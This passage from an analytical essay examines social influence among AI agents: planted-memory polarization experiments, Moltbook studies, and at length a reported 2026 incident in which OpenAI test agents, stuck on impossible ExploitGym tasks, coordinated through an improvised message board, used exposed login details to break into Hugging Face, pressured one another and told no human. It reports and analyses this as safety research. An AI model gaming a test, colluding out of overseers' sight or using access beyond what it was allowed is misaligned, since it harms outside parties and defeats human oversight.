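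Memory also gives outsiders a way to influence a group. *GraphWake* (Bu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated discussions of consciousness and related subjects among 30 to 50 agents, and planted arguments with 10 per cent of them that supported the positions they already held. After five rounds, the average variance of opinions was 0.146, compared with 0.098 without the planted arguments. The distance between camps, measured with an index that accounts for their sizes, rose from 0.130 to 0.213. The index has a maximum of 0.5, for two equal camps at opposite ends of the scale. If the camps were equal in size, their average positions would have moved from about 0.26 on either side of neutral to about 0.43.

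Bu and colleagues reinforced opposing positions and measured the distance between them, so they studied camp polarization, although they call it group polarization. Both measures rose in 44 of 48 comparisons across two models and three memory programs. Agents that had received no planted arguments also changed.

What the agents read stayed roughly balanced between positions throughout, so an operator who checked only the current feed would have seen nothing wrong while the stored arguments went on affecting the discussion. Operators therefore need to check the agents' notes as well. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect depended on memory, because the agents had memory both with and without the planted arguments. Deleting the notes halfway through would help to measure this.

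### A social network of agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, lets researchers observe agents outside experiments. It opened in January 2026 and works like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic-based communities. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted 184,909 agents that had posted or commented by early October. About 124,000 were active in the busiest week, soon after the launch, but the weekly number later fell by more than 90 per cent.

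Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, found signs that the network changes its members. They looked at 9,214 agents that had written a description of themselves and compared each agent's posts before and after its most upvoted post. In 71 per cent of the agents, the later posts were less similar to the self-description. The researchers interpret this as drift caused by social reward.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents had almost no influence on one another. The researchers tested whether an agent's later posts became more like its own popular posts and less like its unpopular ones. The shift was no larger than when they shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on another agent's post did not make the commenter's later posts more similar to that post either. Agents were as likely to move away from the network's average content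 as towards it, and the most active agents changed least.

Both findings could be correct, because an agent can drift from its self-description without moving towards what others reward. Li and colleagues' test is better evidence about influence because it uses shuffled votes to estimate what would happen by chance. Feng and colleagues have no equivalent comparison group of agents whose posts never became popular, and their data show that agents drifted from their descriptions during their first week anyway. Also, on one day in February, 96 per cent of all posts were automated messages for trading a token. If the comparison includes these messages, many agents would seem to depart from their descriptions that day.

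The descriptions had little influence on what the agents posted to begin with. Only 5.8 per cent of posts resembled their author's description closely enough to pass a threshold that 5 per cent of random pairings of posts and descriptions would pass. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that 97.9 per cent of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile. If an agent hardly followed its description, moving away from it is weak evidence that the agent's character changed.

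The finding of inertia also has a weakness. Li and colleagues compared posts by similarity of meaning, using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers. These numbers tend to reflect the subject of a text better than the side it takes, so an agent that went from mild criticism of human control to calls for rebellion might appear to have changed very little. None of these studies followed agents' positions on a particular issue through a discussion, so none tests for group polarization.

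It is also unclear how much the agents remember. Li and colleagues list memory among Moltbook's features, while Zerhoudi and colleagues say its agents have no persistent memory between sessions. OpenClaw, the program that runs them, can keep memory files, so how much an agent remembers may depend on its operator. An agent that forgets each discussion can't be gradually radicalized by it, which may be one reason the agents influenced one another so little.

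### Complaints and quarrels

Moltbook's agents object to one another's behaviour. The network carried nearly 600,000 of the token messages. Agents in communities unrelated to trading wrote 886 different posts about them, and Feng and colleagues classified 305 of these posts as complaints. Some complaints came from communities that the messages had not reached. The researchers call this enforcement of norms, but they do not show that the complaints stopped any agent.

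Open conflict is rare, but hostile comments are more common under hostile posts. In Feng and colleagues' data, 13.7 per cent of comments on hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6 per cent on other posts. They attribute this to contagion, but a divisive subject could attract hostile comments even if the post itself was polite. Most hostile comments received no reply.

Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, studied negative language more generally, using posts and comments up to May 2026. Negative posts received 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones. But only 30 per cent of replies to negative messages were negative, while 53 per cent were neutral. If every reply to a negative message had the same 30 per cent chance of being negative, fewer than 3 in 100 negative messages would lead to three negative replies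 in a row. The researchers also found little sign that negativity carried over from one day to the next.

Moltbook is a poor setting for escalation because its agents hardly talk to each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4 per cent of agents who posted never returned to the discussion under their own post, and that 64.6 per cent of the connections between comments and posts involved no argument for or against anything. People in group polarization experiments have to listen and reply to one another, which few of these agents do.

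### Operators, training and assigned characters

Many of Moltbook's accounts may not be independent agents. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled its 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook had no way to check that an account acted autonomously. If 88 accounts start promoting the same cause, they may have persuaded one another, or one person may have edited their instructions. Feng and colleagues cite another study that used the timing of posts to identify human involvement and traced many of Moltbook's viral episodes to people.

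Agents also take instructions from the network itself. Every 30 minutes, they fetch a file of instructions from Moltbook and work through it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents did not follow general advice, such as encouragement to upvote good posts, until it became an explicit step in the file. When Moltbook redesigned the file in March, daily posts fell by half. A researcher unaware of the redesign might have looked for a social explanation.

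Shared training can also make agents appear to influence one another. Two agents built on the same model may agree because each would have expressed the same opinion alone, so researchers need to know what each would have said without the other. The models' training text also includes discussions of echo chambers and group polarization. Sarangi and colleagues mention critics who question whether group behaviour in these simulations emerges from interaction at all, since the models could be reproducing patterns from that text.

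Assigned characters cause a similar problem. Researchers often tell an agent to play a conservative voter or an activist, and an agent that then becomes more partisan may only be playing the part well. Researchers can check this by comparing the characters with real people. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) matched AI characters with human participants and checked whether each pair's opinions moved in the same direction after deliberation. The humans did not become more hostile to the opposing group on any of the negative statements they rated. If AI characters became more hostile in the same discussion, they would be acting out an idea of partisan behavior that did not match how these people behaved.

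## What does the Hugging Face attack show about AI agents in groups?

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which was testing how well its models could break into software. They had no political characters to act out, and OpenAI had meant to keep each agent isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, though nobody had told them to, and about 700 of these joined the attack.

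*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides most of the public evidence on how the agents treated one another. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI working with the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the models wrote out before acting. OpenAI published its own technical report at the same time.

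### From a request for help to an attack

Each agent had a task from a test called ExploitGym. The agent had to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw did not lead to the flag. One agent concluded that its task was impossible, then noticed that other agents were using the same internal store of software. It could create folders there, so it put a request for ideas in a folder's name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

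| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July, late evening | An agent asks the others for ideas about its impossible task |
| Within an hour | Another agent suggests a way to work out the flag for any task without using the flaw |
| 9 July, morning | Agents divide up projects to make this cheat look legitimate, and one asks whether anybody has login details for Hugging Face |
| 10 July, morning | An agent finds working login details exposed online and posts them |
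| 11 July, 04:40 | The same agent gets private data out of a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, about noon | Hundreds of agents switch to the attack |
| 12 July, 01:30 | Many agents stop running at once, for reasons the investigators could not establish |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |

This looks like a slippery slope. Asking a colleague for ideas is harmless, sharing a cheat is a little worse, and using a stranger's login to learn more about the test is worse still. In less than three days, the group went from asking for ideas to breaking into another company.

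But most of the agents did not go through these steps one by one. Early on 11 July, about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. The share rose above 90 per cent after one agent confirmed that it could access Hugging Face's files. Agents that first found the board that day joined in very quickly, although they had played no part in the events that led to the attack. Incremental commitment describes the group better than its typical member, because a newcomer that reads the board starts from the point the group has already reached.

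Part of what looks like escalation in July may also have been habits the model already had, so the agents may have been further along at the start than the request for help suggests. OpenAI found that agents had been leaving one another notes during training since May, and that one had already used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face login to look for a missing file. Some agents earned rewards in training for getting around restrictions, and this behaviour became more common as training went on.

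### A memory that outlasts its agents

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the agent that had started the board, but a much larger computing budget. The older agent sent it a file of notes, and the new agent took over the research. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work traceable to it.

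When an agent's computer reset, the agent's memory went back to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent found messages of its own that it did not remember sending.

Conventions spread in the same way, though not always at the first attempt. On 9 July an agent created a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent did the same, apparently independently, and a few agents with the same task number began to exchange messages through such folders. Later still, an agent looked at a third agent's inbox and set up one like it, which eventually collected 124 entries. After 13 July, a new wave of agents found the board and adopted the signatures that the first wave had used to prove who had written a message.

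Mistakes also spread between the agents. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had not used the specified flaw. The agent that started the board passed this on to its successor as a fact, and much of the attack was an attempt to learn about the check. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have had full marks by submitting the flags they had worked out.

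Other false beliefs did not last as long. When one agent predicted the next wave of computer resets, the others soon saw that the prediction was wrong. They could watch for resets, but no agent could report its score, because each one stopped running once it submitted its answer. Agents that share a memory can use it to correct errors they can test, but an untested guess stored there can also look like common knowledge.

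### Did the agents pressure one another?

Wijk and colleagues report that 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and that over 90 per cent of them quickly joined it. Some of those that joined may have helped only briefly.

This rate describes only the agents on the board, and it probably overstates how readily agents in general would join an attack. Most of those on the board had gone looking for a way to cheat before they found the board. They were also a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. Even if there were only 20,000, the 1,200 on the board would be 6 per cent of them.

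The investigators had a model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list each agent's reasons for joining. An agent could have several.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Login details or computers for shared use | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
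| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| A way to reset the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Nearly all of the agents wanted something from Hugging Face that they thought would help with the test. Agents that act alike because they share a goal are not necessarily conforming, just as a hundred people who run out of a burning building are not conforming. The list doesn't include hostility to Hugging Face either. The agents' actions became more extreme, but unlike a radicalized person, they were not taking a side in a conflict.

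One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is the best single piece of evidence for social influence, but the agent also cited the impossible task, and the quote doesn't show whether either reason would have been enough alone.

Pressure is easier to see in the experiments that agents ran on themselves. To learn how the test worked, the group needed some agents to risk failing their own tasks. One agent promised to do this, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another told it that the result would "save hundreds" and added "please honor commit". The first agent wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". It seems to have gone ahead, although the investigators did not confirm this.

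Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw "enlightened self-sacrifice" in the attack, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. But by their own account, many of the agents that volunteered had little to lose, because they had already seen their flag and thought the scorer would fail them anyway. One wrote that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". In this they differ from a person who volunteers for a suicide mission, who gives up a life he could have kept.

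Agents did not always go along with the group. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments prepared to run it, but then decided that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit to the others and withdrew minutes before submitting its answer.

But self-interest does not fully explain why the agents did more for one another than their own tasks required. Some agents set up scripts to send information to the board after the agents had stopped running, when it could no longer help them. The investigators saw few explicit trades and no sign that agents tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

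### Knowing it was wrong and doing it anyway

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorized access only to the "target server, not HF infra". Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test.

So the agents' actions changed without any visible change in what they said was allowed. In McCauley and Moskalenko's terms, they moved up the action pyramid but not the opinion pyramid. Based on Festinger's theory, we would expect the agents to justify themselves afterwards by coming to describe the attack as legitimate. Some did offer excuses, such as that the task was impossible, but they still acknowledged the rule they had broken.

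The parallel with people is weaker than it looks. Someone who believes that stealing is wrong usually feels some resistance to stealing, but a model can state that an act is out of scope, much as it would summarize any other instruction, without being disposed to avoid it. If that happened in this attack, the agents may have had no conviction for the group to overcome.

Nobody asked the agents for their views before and after they found the board, so a change could also have gone unnoticed. This part of the analysis covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, drawn at random from about 285 that OpenAI had selected because they contained signs of the intrusion.

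### Refusals, a veto and silence

At least one agent called what it saw on the board malicious and declined to take part. *Deviant Machines* (2026), an analysis of the incident as a form of deviance, quotes a refusal from OpenAI's report in which an agent described the attack as "clearly unethical" and added "We won't". Another agent would not reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines, but it kept using login details that it had no right to use.

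In one case, an agent dropped an idea because another agent objected. The first agent had access to somebody's email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for consent or a veto. The second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get into a system.

The investigators say only that the agent that cast the veto probably took part in the attack, but its name appears to be that of the agent that had found the Hugging Face login details. While the group was breaking into a company's computers, this agent objected to deceiving a person. The agent that was unsure what was right had asked another member, as in a closed militant group.

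The veto worked because an agent had asked the others and waited for an answer. On another occasion, an agent announced a riskier plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and treated their silence as permission. The other agents may not have read the message in time, whereas members of a militant cell may keep quiet out of fear, but in both cases silence lets the riskier plan go ahead.

A search of all the transcripts found only three to six real cases of agents that considered telling a human, and none of them did. One reasoned that it was not its task to report exposed login details. Another noted that there was no user to notify. Some raised their concerns on the board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

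On 27 June, OpenAI staff investigating an alert traced it to agents that were using the software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Friends and relatives of lone attackers often hear of a plan in advance, and here too, staff had part of the information but did not see what it meant.

### Impossible tasks and trained habits

The impossible tasks explain much of what happened. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to take part, presumably because they had more time to exhaust legitimate approaches.

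Training may have led the agents to cooperate with strangers, since being stuck does not by itself make anyone do so. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. It was supposed to work with them through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents improvised their own communication channels, and the training reinforced this. In one of the training runs behind the model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data, rose sharply.

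Because so many of the agents were copies of one model, they could also behave alike without influencing one another. For example, at least two agents seem to have invented the inbox folders separately. Similarly, the agent that started the main board did not know that different agents had set up another board about five hours earlier.

Similarity alone can't account for the sudden rise from 20 to over 90 per cent, which followed a particular discovery. Agents could have responded to the news that the method worked, which would be an exchange of information, or to seeing others use it, which would be closer to conformity. These possibilities resemble the two explanations of group polarization.

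Accounts of what the agents wanted also differ, and *Deviant Machines* sets out three. Hugging Face inferred that they were after the answers, METR that most were curious about the scorer, and OpenAI that they were trying to satisfy a requirement the scorer never checked. In all three, the agents were trying to beat the test. The last two are compatible, and both fit the fact that agents could already work out the flags.

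### What would they have done alone?

The investigation can't show how the same agents would have behaved without the board. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, so they show almost nothing about the tens of thousands that never did. Some of those agents may have tried to attack Hugging Face by themselves, or given up.

In later experiments, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the first step with a group of agents, half of which could not finish their tasks. One line in a configuration file that listed a shared message board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. The difference from a control version would arise by chance only about 3 times in 10,000. But none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so no agent passed on a key. If the key holders were the ones that could finish, this suggests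 that agents seek one another out when they are stuck rather than whenever they can.

*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), another reproduction, told agents in their prompt that they had been trained to collaborate, and the agents then asked other agents for help much more often. The paper calls this crude evidence about training, since telling a model it was trained to collaborate is not the same as rewarding it for months. Almost all of the agents tried to cheat, so peer pressure could hardly have increased cheating itself. A group might still affect whether agents go further and break into another company.

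Researchers could test this by giving agents the same impossible task and the same harmless stand-in for the Hugging Face login. Some would work alone, some would read how to use the login, and some would also read that hundreds of other agents were using it. If the last two groups behaved alike, any difference from the agents working alone would be due to the instructions rather than the other agents' example.

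The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. It made errors they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They did not closely check its list of the 100 agents' reasons. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule this out.

In September 2026, Von Arx and others published another message board used by OpenAI's agents. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) analysed that case statistically and found that every unexplained zero in its results was a programming error. The finding that no agent alerted a human also rests on an automated search, though OpenAI did not learn of the attack from its agents. It connected them to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.
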